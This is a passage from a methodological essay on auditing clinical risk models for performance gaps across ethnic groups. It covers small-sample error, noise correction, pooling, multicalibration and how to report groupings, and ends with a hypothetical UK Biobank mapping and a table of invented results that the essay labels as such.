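The next table uses published Californian figures to make a rough version of Movva and colleagues' comparison for the basic PREVENT equation, with *K* as the divisor in the standard deviations. The broad groups are White, Black, Hispanic and Asian in Yan and colleagues' study, and White, Asian and Pacific Islander in Au and colleagues'. Only the Hispanic and Asian categories have detailed groups.

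| Study | Measure | Variation between broad groups | Variation within broad groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yan and colleagues | C statistic | 0.022 | 0.015 |
| Yan and colleagues | Calibration slope | 0.136 | 0.059 |
| Au and colleagues | C statistic | 0.007 | 0.020 |
| Au and colleagues | Predicted ÷ observed risk | 0.156 | 0.122 |

The within-group figure is larger in only one of the four rows. Dividing by *K* − 1 instead gives the same result. Chance differences between small groups inflate some of the within-group figures, so the true hidden variation is probably smaller still.

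One reason for the contrast with Boston is that PREVENT's errors differ so much between broad groups. It predicts too little disease for White adults and too much for Asian adults, which a comparison of just those two groups would show. The same comparison would show almost no problem with ranking in Au and colleagues' data. The C statistics for White and Asian adults differ by 0.009, while those for the Asian groups differ from one another by up to 0.068.

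## Why very small groups also mislead

Splitting a broad group can reveal a real performance gap, but it also makes the estimate for each smaller group less certain. Even if a model works equally well for everyone, its measured performance will differ between small groups by chance, and those differences can look like unfairness.

### Sampling error in one group

Sensitivity is the share of people with an outcome whom the model flags, so it equals 100% minus the false negative rate. The standard error (typical chance error) of a measured rate is:

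- standard error = √( *p* × (1 − *p*) ÷ *n* )

For sensitivity, *p* is the true value and *n* is the number of cases, meaning people in the group who have the outcome. Suppose the true sensitivity is 80% in every group. The standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2 ÷ 25), or 8 percentage points, for a group with 25 cases, compared with 2 points for a group with 400.

With 25 cases, the measured sensitivity would fall between 64% and 96% in about 98% of samples. A researcher who saw 64% in one group and 96% in another would probably suspect a serious problem, even though the model works equally well for both.

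### Chance widens the spread between groups

Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, showed that chance does not simply make disparity summaries less precise. It pushes them upwards. For the variance across groups (the version that divides by *K* − 1), the effect has an exact formula:

- expected observed variance = true variance + average sampling variance

If five groups each have 25 cases and a true sensitivity of 80%, sampling error alone will give their observed sensitivities a standard deviation of about 8 percentage points. The gap between the highest and lowest will average about 19 points, even though the groups do not truly differ. The average gap would be about 9 points with two such groups and 25 points with ten.

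Dividing people into smaller groups therefore tends to make the same model look less fair. Lum and colleagues simulated 5,000 people divided into between 5 and 150 equal groups and calculated six common summaries of the differences between groups, including the largest gap and the ratio of highest to lowest. All six overstated the true differences, and the overstatement grew with the number of groups. The Boston emergency department study partly accounted for this by reducing its broad groups to the average size of its detailed ones.

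### How many cases a comparison needs

The power of a test is its chance of detecting a gap that really exists. Researchers often aim for 80% power with a 5% significance level, which gives this approximate formula for comparing two rates, *p*₁ and *p*₂:

- cases needed in each group = (1.96 + 0.84)² × ( *p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂) ) ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the power. Telling a sensitivity of 80% from one of 75% requires 7.85 × (0.16 + 0.1875) ÷ 0.0025 ≈ 1,090 cases in each group.

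UK Biobank has only 236 Bangladeshi participants, too few to provide the required 1,090 cases. About 69% of its 1,574 Chinese participants would need to have the outcome to reach that number. Our Future Health has 20,485 Chinese participants, so it could reach 1,090 cases for an outcome that affects just over 5% of them. The requirement is lower when the other group is very large, because nearly all the chance error then comes from the small group. Comparing a minority group with UK Biobank's White participants would require between 500 and 600 minority cases.

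The next table uses the rough estimates of cardiovascular cases in the QRISK3 evaluation on UK Biobank and assumes a true sensitivity of about 80%. Its last two columns give the smallest gap that a statistical test would have an 80% chance of detecting.

| Group | Estimated cases | Standard error | Gap from White participants | Gap from another group of the same size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bangladeshi | 8 | 14 points | 40 points | 56 points |
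| Pakistani | 70 | 5 points | 13 points | 19 points |
| Chinese | 75 | 5 points | 13 points | 18 points |
| Indian | 230 | 3 points | 7 points | 10 points |

If true sensitivity were 80% in all four groups, measured sensitivity would still vary between them by chance, with an expected standard deviation of about 8 percentage points. The Bangladeshi group would account for 80% of that sampling variance. Excluding it would reduce the standard deviation to about 4 points, which helps explain why researchers exclude very small groups, but it would also leave sensitivity unmeasured for Bangladeshi participants.

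Low power also distorts the gaps that researchers do find. When they compare a group of 25 cases with a very large one, the gap has to be at least about 16 points to reach significance. If the true gap were 5 points, any significant result in the right direction would overstate it at least threefold.

Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026), in *KAISEN*, tested a fairness audit on synthetic patient records for 16 diseases. They measured the gap between groups as the larger of the differences in true and false positive rates. The gap between age groups averaged 11 percentage points and was not significant for any disease. But the smallest age group had about 30 cases, so the test could reliably detect only gaps of about 33 points or more. The lack of significant gaps was therefore not evidence that the model treated age groups equally.

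Dividing the records into five racial groups left about nine cases in the smallest, for which the detectable gap was 60 points. The measured gap averaged 27 points, yet it was significant for 11 of the 16 diseases. This is possible because Roy and colleagues based the 60-point threshold on the smallest group, and a gap between two larger groups can be significant well below it. The formula for the detectable gap helps estimate what a test might miss, but it can't show that a significant gap is false.

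### Subtracting the expected noise

Since chance adds a known amount to the variance on average, researchers can subtract it. Lum and colleagues recommend a correction that statisticians have used since the 1950s:

1. Calculate the variance of the measured rates across groups.
2. Estimate each group's sampling variance from its own rate and number of cases, as *p* × (1 − *p*) ÷ *n*.
3. Average the sampling variances and subtract the result from the first figure.
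4. If the answer is negative, report zero.

If the observed standard deviation across the five groups of 25 cases were 10 points, the corrected variance would be 100 − 64, or 36, and the corrected standard deviation would be 6 points.

Uncertainty intervals need a further correction. Researchers often compute them by bootstrapping, which means recalculating a result on many random samples drawn from the original data. The original data already contain chance error, and each new sample adds more. With 25 cases, the standard error rises from 8 points to about 11. Lum and colleagues simulated 100 groups of 50 people with no true differences between the groups. With no correction, or with only the first one, the 95% bootstrap intervals never contained the true value of zero. When they subtracted both sources of chance error, 99.7% of the intervals contained it.

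The correction changed a conclusion in real data. Lum and colleagues trained a model to predict which Americans earned more than $50,000 a year and compared its sensitivity across five racial groups. The smallest group made up 0.9% of the test set, or about 130 people. The uncorrected interval excluded zero, which suggested a definite disparity, but the corrected interval included zero.

A corrected figure is still unreliable with few groups. With five groups of 25 cases each and no true differences, it would be above zero about 40% of the time. If the true standard deviation were 5 points, it would be zero about 42% of the time. The method also fails when a group's measured rate is 0% or 100%, because step 2 then gives a sampling variance of zero. If a model flagged all five cases in a group, for example, the method would treat its sensitivity for that group as exactly known. The corrected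 figure also describes the spread across all groups, so it can't identify which group the model serves badly.

### Testing many groups at once

Researchers usually test each group separately to find the ones with a gap. At a 5% significance level, 26 independent tests have a 74% chance of producing at least one false alarm when no real gap exists.

The simplest remedy for multiple testing, the Bonferroni correction, divides the significance level by the number of tests. With 20 tests, telling 80% sensitivity from 75% at this stricter level takes about 2,080 cases in each group, up from 1,090.

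*Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) instead uses the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of flagged groups that are false alarms. Researchers rank the *p*-values from smallest to largest. The threshold for each is its rank divided by the number of tests, multiplied by 0.05. They then flag every group up to the last one whose *p*-value is at or below its threshold. Suppose five groups have *p*-values of 0.004, 0.018, 0.028, 0.20 and 0.60. The thresholds are 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.05, so the procedure flags the first three groups, while Bonferroni would flag only the first.

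The standard version of the procedure assumes that the tests are independent or positively related. More importantly here, it does not increase statistical power. A group with eight cases will rarely have a small *p*-value even if the model performs badly for that group, and any correction makes the group harder to flag.

### Partial pooling, worked by hand

Partial pooling is a compromise between merging groups and separating them. Each group keeps its own estimate, but the method moves that estimate towards a shared mean, and moves it further when the group has little data. Herlihy, Truong and colleagues (2024), in *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups*, give the formula for a common version:

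- pooled estimate = shared mean + *w* × (group's measured rate − shared mean)
- *w* = true variance between groups ÷ (true variance between groups + group's sampling variance)

A weight of 1 leaves the group's result unchanged, and a weight of 0 replaces it with the shared mean, as if the researchers had merged the groups.

Suppose the shared mean is 80% and the corrected standard deviation between groups is 4 points, so the true variance is 16. The model flags 60% of cases in each of two groups, one with 25 cases and one with 400. For simplicity, the example uses the sampling variances calculated earlier for a sensitivity of 80%.

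| | 25 cases | 400 cases |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling variance | 64 | 4 |
| Weight (*w*) | 16 ÷ 80 = 0.2 | 16 ÷ 20 = 0.8 |
| Pooled estimate | 80 + 0.2 × (−20) = 76% | 80 + 0.8 × (−20) = 64% |

Pooling moves the small group's estimate from 20 points below the mean to 4 points below, which is sensible if the low result was mostly bad luck. When groups' true rates follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 4 points, pooling cuts the typical error for a group of 25 cases from 8 points to 3.6.

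But if the model's true sensitivity in the small group is 60%, it misses 10 of the 25 cases, while the pooled estimate implies that it misses six. The unpooled result is 2.5 standard errors below the shared mean of 80%, enough for an ordinary significance test to detect the difference. The pooled estimate's 95% interval, about 69% to 83%, includes the shared mean but excludes the true value of 60%. The pooled estimate would fall below 70% only if the model flagged fewer than 30% of the group's cases.

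Pooling data across groups can hide an outlying group because the method assumes that such outliers are very rare. If group rates follow a bell curve with a mean of 80% and a standard deviation of 4 points, a true rate of 60% is five standard deviations below the mean. Pooling can therefore make estimates more accurate on average but least accurate for the groups that a fairness check is most meant to find.

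Choosing a shared mean also means choosing a grouping. Researchers could pull the Bangladeshi result towards the mean for South Asians, for all Asians or for everyone in UK Biobank. With only eight cases, that choice could affect the result more than the group's own data does.

### Estimating small groups by regression

Herlihy and colleagues extended this idea with a regression that predicts a model's performance in each group from the group's characteristics. They tested it on American hospital records of people with diabetes, dividing 5,000 admissions into 32 groups by race, age and sex. Nearly half of the groups had fewer than 25 admissions.

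Their regression includes a term for each race, age band and sex, and one for each combination of the three. It can also use group averages, such as the average number of earlier hospital visits. A penalty shrinks the terms towards zero unless the data clearly support them, and the researchers choose its strength by testing the predictions on held-out data. The estimates range from each group's raw result when there is no penalty to the same value for every group when the penalty is very strong.

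For the small groups, both the regression and ordinary partial pooling were much more accurate than raw results, and they performed about equally well. The regression's confidence intervals were up to 20% narrower than the standard ones and still contained the true value about as often as they should.

The method works best when groups share characteristics that predict performance. For example, an estimate for older Hispanic women can draw on results for other women, other older people and other Hispanic people. A list of ethnic groups has less of this overlap, although researchers could add a term shared by Indian, Pakistani and Bangladeshi participants. If the model fails a small group for a reason that no related group shares, the penalty will tend to remove that failure from the estimate.

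Herlihy and colleagues found no significant variation in the false negative rate across the diabetes groups. They attribute this to small samples and warn against reading it as proof of equal performance.

The researchers also re-analysed speech recognition errors in 4,282 recordings of 105 Black and white speakers. Treating every recording as independent suggested that race and sex had a combined effect beyond their separate ones, but the evidence for this disappeared once the researchers averaged each person's results. Repeated measurements of the same people can make a small group look much larger than it is, as siblings can in the Human Connectome Project.

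### Borrowing data from outside the sample

Instead of drawing on other groups, researchers can draw on people outside the test sample. Wastvedt, Huling and Wolfson (2023), in *Counterfactual fairness for small subgroups*, begin by rewriting the false negative rate:

- group's false negative rate = overall false negative rate × (group's share of missed cases ÷ group's share of all cases)

If a model misses 20% of all cases, and a group accounts for 2% of all cases but 3% of the missed ones, the group's false negative rate is 30% (20% × 3/2).

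The method estimates these shares partly from patients' characteristics, such as their illnesses and medicines. A second model uses these characteristics to predict how likely a patient is to belong to each group. Researchers can train this model on patients without a risk score or known outcome, so a hospital's wider records may be enough. The method gives the outside data more weight when they improve these predictions.

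The central assumption of Wastvedt and colleagues' method is that once researchers know a patient's characteristics, the patient's group adds no information about the outcome. The Californian heart data cast doubt on this because PREVENT overpredicted risk for Filipino patients but not for Mexican patients with similar risk factors. Wastvedt and colleagues report that their estimates held up in simulations that broke the assumption, but they can't test every way it might fail.

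One study applied a new estimation method to a COVID-19 risk model at a health system in the American Midwest, with 3,649 patients in the test sample and 8,449 outside it. The new estimates were considerably more precise for Black patients, only 11 of whom were in the missed-case category. For American Indian and Alaska Native patients, who made up 1.5% of the sample, the uncertainty interval ran from 0% to 100%.

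The outside data contributed almost nothing, with a weight of 0.004 out of a possible 1, so most of the gain for Black patients must have come from the rewritten formula and its assumption. The two samples also differed noticeably. For example, Asian patients made up 11.2% of the outside sample and 4.2% of the inside sample. Even with this method, the researchers had too few Pacific Islanders to analyse separately, so they merged 14 of them with the Asian patients.

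A related method fills in missing ethnicity labels with probabilities based on names and addresses. *De-Biasing the Bias* (Wastvedt, Snoke and colleagues, 2024) showed that errors in those probabilities can bias the measured gap, especially when those errors are related to the model's mistakes.

### Searching for badly served groups

All of these methods need a list of groups. Another approach searches the data for groups in which the model performs badly, whatever their members have in common.

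*A Statistical Framework for Data-Driven Discovery of Differential Performance* (Neher and Wolfson, 2026) proposes an "unfairness tree". The method compares predicted risks with outcomes across each available characteristic and tests whether they diverge more than chance would explain. If they do, it splits the patients at the point of greatest divergence and repeats the process in each resulting group. It stops when no further split is significant or the tree reaches a set depth.

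In simulations with 1,000 patients and no real differences, the tree made a false split 4.8% of the time, close to the intended 5%. It split 94% of the time when the model was severely miscalibrated for some patients. But when the miscalibration was small, it identified the responsible characteristics only 6% of the time.

Neher and Wolfson also tested six models that predict death after a heart attack, using trial data from 30,510 patients. The trees repeatedly selected age, sex, blood pressure and the severity of heart failure. For one model, a tree found a group of 5,013 patients whose risk the model underestimated. These patients were treated outside the United States, had taken longer to get relief from chest pain and had no earlier cardiovascular disease, a combination that no standard list of demographic groups would include.

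Searching for groups with large gaps also picks out groups whose gaps are large by chance, so the reported gap tends to be too large. Neher and Wolfson call their estimates exploratory and checked them on separate patients. Their results were more stable when they ignored groups with fewer than 50 people, but even a group of 50 has only about five cases if 10% of patients have the outcome.

Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2026), in *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI*, looked for subgroups in images instead of patient records. They used a clustering program to sort 22,281 test chest X-rays into 15 clusters, then measured how accurately their model identified an enlarged heart in each. Accuracy ranged from 61% to about 92% across the clusters, compared with 87% for White patients, 86% for Asian patients and 83% for Black patients. The clusters mostly reflected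 how staff had taken the X-ray and whether tubes or devices were visible, so comparing broad racial groups would have missed the largest differences.

Some of that range follows from the method, because the program used the model's own predictions to form the clusters. In the worst cluster, the model labelled almost every heart as enlarged, so it caught 98% of the true cases but correctly cleared only 2% of the other patients. The share of patients with an enlarged heart also varied from 8% to 61% across clusters, which affects accuracy by itself. Bissoto and colleagues could not explain every cluster. A hospital that finds an unexplained cluster knows that the model fails for some images but may not know which future patients are at risk.

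Search methods also set a minimum group size, explicitly or implicitly. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) describes a test of whether a model performs well enough in every group above a chosen share of the population. The model can perform poorly in a smaller group without affecting the result.

### Multicalibration

A model can be well calibrated for a broad group while overstating risk for some of its members and understating it for others. *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, 2017) introduced multicalibration to address this problem. A multicalibrated model must be approximately calibrated within every group in a specified collection, including groups that overlap. If it gives some patients a 30% risk of diabetes, about 30% of the Chinese patients among them should develop it, and so should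 about 30% of the women and 30% of the Chinese women over 60.

The collection can contain every group that a simple rule can define, so nobody has to decide in advance whether "Asian" or "Chinese" is the right category. The price is data. Recent work measures the error for each group in this way:

- group's error = sum over predicted values of (share of all people who are in the group and have that prediction × absolute difference between the prediction and their average outcome)

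The multicalibration error is the largest of these sums. According to *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026), keeping it below *ε* takes roughly 1/*ε*³ people when the number of groups can grow as *ε* shrinks. Ordinary calibration takes roughly 1/*ε*², as does calibration for a small fixed list of groups. For an *ε* of 0.01, that is 1,000,000 people instead of 10,000, leaving out constants and logarithmic factors.

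These are worst-case figures for building a model. In *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration with an ERM Oracle*, Okoroafor (2026) found that when the collection is too large for a computer to go through group by group, algorithms have to rely on a search routine, which can require data from many more people. He also proved that, for some collections, estimating an existing model's multicalibration error is computationally intractable under a standard assumption, even though building a multicalibrated model is feasible. An outside auditor could therefore face a harder task than the developer.

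The formula gives small groups almost no protection because it weights each group's error by its size. Chinese participants make up 0.3% of UK Biobank, so even if every prediction for them were wrong by 50 percentage points, their weighted error would be only about 0.0016. A model could meet a guarantee of 0.01 and still fail them completely. Limiting their average error to 10 points would require an *ε* of about 0.0003, for which 1/*ε*³ is around 30 billion people. Checking the Chinese group directly would take far fewer people, because the guarantee also requires extreme precision for every large group.

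Hébert-Johnson and colleagues used a stricter definition, under which the error within each group must be small whatever the group's size. But their guarantee covers only groups above a minimum share of the population. In the simplest version of their bound, halving that minimum multiplies the number of people needed by 64.

Multicalibration also does not remove differences in false negative rates. In the earlier example of two groups with perfectly accurate predictions, the model missed 25% of cases in one group and 57% in the other. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues argue that such gaps need not be a sign of discrimination. They compare a city where a forecaster correctly gives each day an 80% chance of rain with one where the chance is 20%. Every sunny day in the first city had a forecast of likely rain, but nobody could have identified those days in advance. A hospital that wants to know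 what share of cases its model misses in each group still has to measure those rates separately, with enough cases in each group.

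## How to choose and report a grouping

Broad groups can hide a performance gap, and very small ones can suggest a gap that doesn't exist, so no single level of detail suits every study. Most published guidance therefore focuses on getting researchers to explain their choice of groups, which few of them do.

### What researchers do now

*An Empirical Analysis of Racial Categories in the Algorithmic Fairness Literature* (Abdu, Pasquetto and Jacobs, 2023) examined 60 fairness papers that mentioned race, all from the first three years (2018 to 2020) of FAccT, a leading conference on algorithmic fairness. Twenty-four used specific racial categories, 12 described methods for racial groups in general and left users to fill in the categories, and 24 mentioned race without defining any groups.

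The 24 papers with specific categories used 14 different schemes, of five kinds:

| Kind of scheme | Papers |
|---|---|
| Black and white | 11 |
| More than two racial groups | 8 |
| White and non-white | 3 |
| Black and non-Black | 2 |
| Skin tone | 2 |

The counts add up to 26 because some papers used more than one scheme. All nine schemes with more than two racial groups included Black and white people, but only five had an Asian category. No paper used exactly the same categories as the US census.

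Only 9 of the 24 papers gave any reason for their categories. Some reasons concerned the setting, such as the racial divisions that matter most in the United States. Others were practical, such as an algorithm that could handle only two groups. Of the three papers that explained what they did with multiracial people, one gave them a "mixed" category, one put them in "other" and one excluded them. The paper with the "mixed" category reported results under three schemes. Asian and Hispanic people had their own categories only in the first, and the paper did not explain whether they had moved to "other" in the second.

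Abdu and colleagues accept that different problems may call for different groups, but they worry that unexplained choices allow manipulation, because a developer could pick the categories that make a system look fair. Their evidence is limited because one researcher classified all the papers, explanations in supplements did not count, and practice at the conference may have changed since 2020.

Medical researchers also favour broad groups. *Ethnic inequalities in multiple long-term health conditions in the United Kingdom* reviewed 84 studies, of which 61 used four ethnic groups or fewer and only 11 used six or more. Brain-imaging researchers have often reported no groups. *Demographic reporting across a decade of neuroimaging* found that 10% of the articles it covered reported participants' race and 4% reported their ethnicity.

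A category can be ambiguous even when a paper names it. Mickel (2024), in *Racial/Ethnic Categories in AI and Algorithmic Fairness*, notes that some American studies count Filipinos as Asian and others count them as Hispanic. Mickel also imagines a dataset whose makers defined "Black" as Australians do, to include Aboriginal people. An American team that reused the dataset without knowing this could believe it had tested a model on African Americans.

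### The case for detailed groups

An average over a broad category can hide a smaller group for which a model works badly. Mickel gives the example of people of Middle Eastern or North African descent, whom American datasets have usually counted as White. A researcher who has only that label can't tell whether a model works badly for this group.

Detailed results are also more useful to later researchers, who can pool small groups across studies. Suppose five studies each test the same model on 25 Bangladeshi patients with diabetes, and its true sensitivity is 80%. Each study's estimate of sensitivity has a standard error of 8 percentage points, but pooling all 125 cases reduces it to 3.6 points. If the studies had published only a figure for Asian patients, nobody could do this calculation.

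Critics of finer groupings argue that there is no natural place to stop dividing. "Indian" includes Punjabis and Tamils, and splitting each of those groups by age and sex soon leaves only a few people in each subgroup. Wang (2025), in *Identities are not Interchangeable*, argues that this problem is serious only in the abstract, because a real study's purpose limits which groups it needs to consider. Researchers testing whether a model breaks discrimination law need only the characteristics that the law protects, and one comparison may be enough to disprove a claim that a model is fair.

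This answer is less helpful to a developer who wants to show that a model works for everyone, because testing a short list of groups cannot show that. Wang accepts that knowledge of the setting is a useful but not definitive guide to choosing groups.

### The case for broad groups

The most practical reason to merge groups is to get more precise estimates. A hospital can do little with a miss rate that might be anywhere from 17% to 48%, and a striking figure from a tiny group may mislead readers who overlook its uncertainty. Merging works well when there is good reason to expect similar performance across the groups. Without such a reason, merging gives a precise average that may describe none of them. Partial pooling is sometimes a better compromise, although it can also hide an unusual group.

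Broad categories also make it easier to compare studies, because most datasets can produce them. Cardenas-Iniguez's *We controlled for race and ethnicity…* lists comparing studies and describing population trends among the good uses of a coding scheme based on the American census. But two groups with the same name may contain different people, as the "Asian" groups in UK Biobank and the Human Connectome Project probably do. Researchers can report a broad result for comparison and also publish the detailed results behind it.

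Privacy is a stronger reason to merge groups, because publishing more detail can reveal more about participants. The Human Connectome Project's *WU-Minn HCP Terms for Access to Restricted Data* (2017) requires every published analysis that uses race or ethnicity to include at least three participants. Even that minimum may not protect them. If a paper reported that a model misdiagnosed all three members of a group, anyone who knew that a person was in the group would learn that person's result.

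Reporting two groupings can also disclose small counts, because readers can subtract one set of figures from the other. Suppose a model misses 12 of 40 cases among Asian patients, and 10 of 38 when the researchers leave out Bangladeshi patients. Readers can work out that two Bangladeshi patients had the disease and that the model missed both. Researchers therefore need to check all their published tables together. The risk of disclosure is a good reason to withhold a particular figure, but not to merge groups that have hundreds of cases each.

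Another argument is that a regulator or court may need results for groups that the law recognises, and an unfamiliar grouping could be hard to use as evidence. But American discrimination law covers national origin as well as race, so a legal purpose does not always require a category as broad as "Asian". In Abdu and colleagues' sample, 27 of the 60 papers described race in terms of legal protection, including some with no stated legal purpose.

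Finally, members of a broad group may face the same discrimination. A doctor who takes Asian patients' pain less seriously may not know or care whether a patient's family came from India or Bangladesh. If developers train a model on that doctor's notes, the resulting errors could affect both groups in the same way, and combining the groups would provide more data to detect them.

This argument depends on how other people see a patient, but biobanks record how participants describe themselves, which can differ. Mickel cites research on the 2010 US census in which Puerto Ricans and Dominicans understood the race question differently and gave answers that did not always match how other Americans would classify them. Shared discrimination is also a poor reason to merge groups when the suspected cause of a model's errors is something else, such as body composition.

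### Race as a relationship, and the risks to participants

Most fairness methods treat race as a fixed attribute of a person, like blood type. Hanna and colleagues argue that race is a relationship that institutions create and maintain, and that treating it as an attribute draws attention away from those institutions. Their objection applies to broad and detailed groups alike. If a model misses more diabetes among Bangladeshi patients, for example, a reader may look for a biological explanation when the cause is that these patients' medical records are less complete.

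Critics of how race is used in research still consider it important to measure race in order to find out whether a system works worse for some people. They object mainly to how researchers define the groups and interpret a gap. Cardenas-Iniguez recommends measuring social and environmental conditions directly instead of using race as a proxy for them, and the HBCD Study, an American study of early brain development, gives its data users similar advice. A fairness check needs data on these conditions as well as ethnicity labels, which can reveal a gap but can't explain it.

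Collecting race and ethnicity labels carries risks. Andrus and Villeneuve warn that people with access to the labels could use them to discriminate, and that researchers or companies may use them in ways participants never expected. They also describe risks to whole groups, because a campaign for fairer algorithms can become a reason for more surveillance, and the organisation that holds the data may end up deciding what counts as unfair treatment.

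Not collecting the data can also do harm. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, many American states and localities did not record patients' race. Andrus and Villeneuve note that this obscured how vulnerable Black, Indigenous and Latino communities were. In an established biobank the labels already exist, so the main remaining decisions are who may use them, for what purpose, and how much detail to publish.

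### Where published guidance agrees and conflicts

In 2023, a National Academies committee recommended that researchers choose groups that fit the research question and consider what communities want to be called. Its remit covered only genetics and excluded other biomedical research and clinical care, so its advice applies directly to a study of polygenic scores but not to one of heart-scan software.

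The National Academies' *Rethinking Race and Ethnicity in Biomedical Research* (2025) recommends that researchers consider at each stage whether using race and ethnicity is appropriate, and explain their reasoning when they publish, according to the Academies' *New Report Calls for Changes to How Biomedical Research Uses Race*. Two other recommendations, summarized in the trade magazine The Pathologist, matter for fairness checks: researchers should report how well biomedical technologies perform across a range of racial and ethnic groups, and they should have a scientific reason, based on the research question, for including or excluding any category.

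Cardenas-Iniguez and a colleague make eleven recommendations for brain-imaging research, including that researchers explain how they coded race and ethnicity, avoid adding them to a statistical model by default, and check whether some groups have more missing data than others. Cardenas-Iniguez also suggests naming genetic groups after their reference data, with the suffix "-like". The UK Biobank participants whom Constantinescu and colleagues called South Asian would then be called "Indian Telugu-like", which makes it much clearer why many people with roots in Pakistan may be missing from the group.

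The Transmitter's *How to use race and ethnicity data responsibly in neuroscience research* recommends that, at a minimum, neuroscience researchers list in their papers all the options participants could choose from, state which ones they merged and explain who is in "other". Mickel proposes a longer form, CIRCSheets, on which the developers of a dataset or model record why they chose their categories and how people came to be in each one.

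These sources agree that researchers should explain their categories, and several warn against treating race as a measure of biology. They disagree about whether everyone should use the same categories. *Recommendations to improve race identification in health records* summarises an earlier review of epidemiology papers that called for standardised classifications and warned against merging categories without justification. A standard list would make studies easier to compare, but it may not suit a particular research question, so the 2023 committee preferred to adapt the groups to each study.

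Lang, Gerold and colleagues (2026), in *Addressing ethical challenges in the reporting of race and ethnicity population descriptors*, offer a way to reconcile these positions. They distinguish procedural standards, which require everyone to explain their categories, from substantive standards, which require everyone to use the same ones. They favour procedural standards because people define race and ethnicity in too many ways for one list to work everywhere. When categories are explained, readers can see when results are not comparable, although the explanation does not by itself make them comparable.

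Sample size and privacy are a second source of conflict. The 2025 committee recommends that every exclusion have a reason based on the research question, so "the group was too small" would not be enough. But Cardenas-Iniguez accepts broad categories when members of a small group might otherwise be identifiable. A sensible compromise is to allow practical reasons but require researchers to state them separately from scientific ones, so that readers don't take a merger made for privacy as evidence that two groups are alike.

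Journal rules have had limited effect so far. Lang and colleagues checked 27 neuroscience journals in mid-2024. Six had no guidance on reporting race and ethnicity, and four had guidance only for clinical trials. Seven followed one of the two most detailed sets of rules, those of *Nature* and the American Medical Association.

One of those seven, *Biological Psychiatry*, requires authors to report race and ethnicity or explain why they have not. Of 61 articles on human participants that it published over about six months, 30 reported race, ethnicity or ancestry, and only one met all the AMA's requirements. Many of those requirements did not apply to that article because its participants were so similar. This is only one journal, but its rules were stricter than most, so stricter rules alone seem unlikely to change what authors do.

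### A procedure for reporting

The following five steps combine the advice above with the statistical problems described in earlier sections:

1. List every original answer, with its code, and show which group it went into.
2. Count everyone who was dropped, by original answer and by reason.
3. Justify each merger for the outcome being studied.
4. Give the number of cases, the number of errors and an uncertainty interval for each detailed group, where disclosure rules allow.
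5. Repeat the analysis with at least one other grouping, chosen before seeing the results.

Two UK Biobank studies show why the first step needs exact codes. *Ribosomal DNA copy number variation associates with hematological profiles and renal function* lists the codes in each of its five named groups and puts "every other participant" in "Other ethnic group", so readers can tell that this sixth group includes people who declined to answer. Based on Fry and colleagues' counts, people without a usable answer, including those who declined, would make up about 38% of the group.

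*Explaining Ethnic Differentials in COVID-19 Mortality* describes its groups in words. It clearly explains that Chinese, Mixed and Other participants were merged because few of them had died of COVID-19. But it describes one of the options in the Asian category as "any other South Asian background", whereas UK Biobank's label is "any other Asian background". A reader could wrongly conclude that the category excludes people with roots in Japan or the Philippines. Giving the option's code, 3004, would have prevented this confusion.

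The second step matters because exclusions can change a group's makeup without changing its name, as the eligibility rules did in the QRISK3 evaluation. A single total for everyone excluded would not show this change.

A justification under the third step may hold for one disease but not another. For instance, South Asian and Chinese adults in California differed much more in heart attacks than in strokes. Similar disease rates are also only indirect support for merging two groups in a fairness check, because a model can still make different errors in each.

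For the fourth step, the Wilson interval is a good choice for small groups:

- interval = ( *p* + *z*² ÷ (2*n*) ± *z* × √( *p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *n* + *z*² ÷ (4*n*²) ) ) ÷ (1 + *z*² ÷ *n*)

Here *p* is the measured rate, *n* is the number of cases, and *z* is 1.96 for a 95% interval. When a model misses none of a group's cases, the ordinary standard error is zero, but the Wilson interval still shows uncertainty. With five cases, it runs from 0% to 43%.

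The fifth step guards against choosing the most flattering grouping, but only if researchers commit to both groupings in advance. Otherwise, they could try ten groupings, publish two, and still mislead readers.

### A filled-in example from UK Biobank

Suppose researchers want to know whether a model that predicts diabetes within ten years misses more cases in some UK Biobank ethnic groups than in others. They take each participant's ethnicity from the answer given at the first visit. Their main grouping keeps Chinese participants separate, and their second follows the current census. The mapping table uses real participant counts from Fry and colleagues, but the decisions and reasons are hypothetical.

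| Recorded answer (codes) | Participants | Main grouping | Second grouping | Reason for the main grouping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White (1, 1001–1003) | 472,837 | White | White | Comparison group; British, Irish and other white results go in a supplement |
| Mixed (2, 2001–2004) | 2,958 | Mixed | Mixed | Kept so that nobody is dropped, but too varied to interpret as one population |
| Indian (3001) | 5,951 | South Asian | Asian | Diabetes is common in all three South Asian groups in Britain; each also has its own result |
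| Pakistani (3002) | 1,837 | South Asian | Asian | As for Indian |
| Bangladeshi (3003) | 236 | South Asian | Asian | As for Indian; also too few cases for a precise result |
| Any other Asian background, or Asian with no further detail (3004, 3) | 1,858 | Asian, unspecified | Asian | Family could come from any part of Asia |
| Black (4, 4001–4003) | 8,066 | Black | Black | Merged for comparison with other studies; Caribbean and African results go in a supplement |
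| Chinese (5) | 1,574 | Chinese | Asian | Diabetes was much less common in Chinese than in South Asian adults in California |
| Other ethnic group (6) | 4,560 | Other | Other | Background unknown; reported but not interpreted |
| Do not know, prefer not to answer, or blank (−1, −3) | 2,778 | Dropped | Dropped | No ethnic group recorded |

The rows add up to 502,655, so readers can confirm that nobody was left out. A real study would need another column for people excluded because they already had diabetes.

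The next table gives invented results for White participants and for everyone whom either grouping counts as Asian.

| Group | Cases | Missed | Miss rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 19,000 | 3,420 | 18% | 17–19% |
| Indian | 600 | 90 | 15% | 12–18% |
| Pakistani | 220 | 44 | 20% | 15–26% |
| Bangladeshi | 30 | 9 | 30% | 17–48% |
| Asian, unspecified | 150 | 30 | 20% | 14–27% |
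| Chinese | 80 | 24 | 30% | 21–41% |
| *South Asian (main grouping)* | 850 | 143 | 17% | 14–19% |
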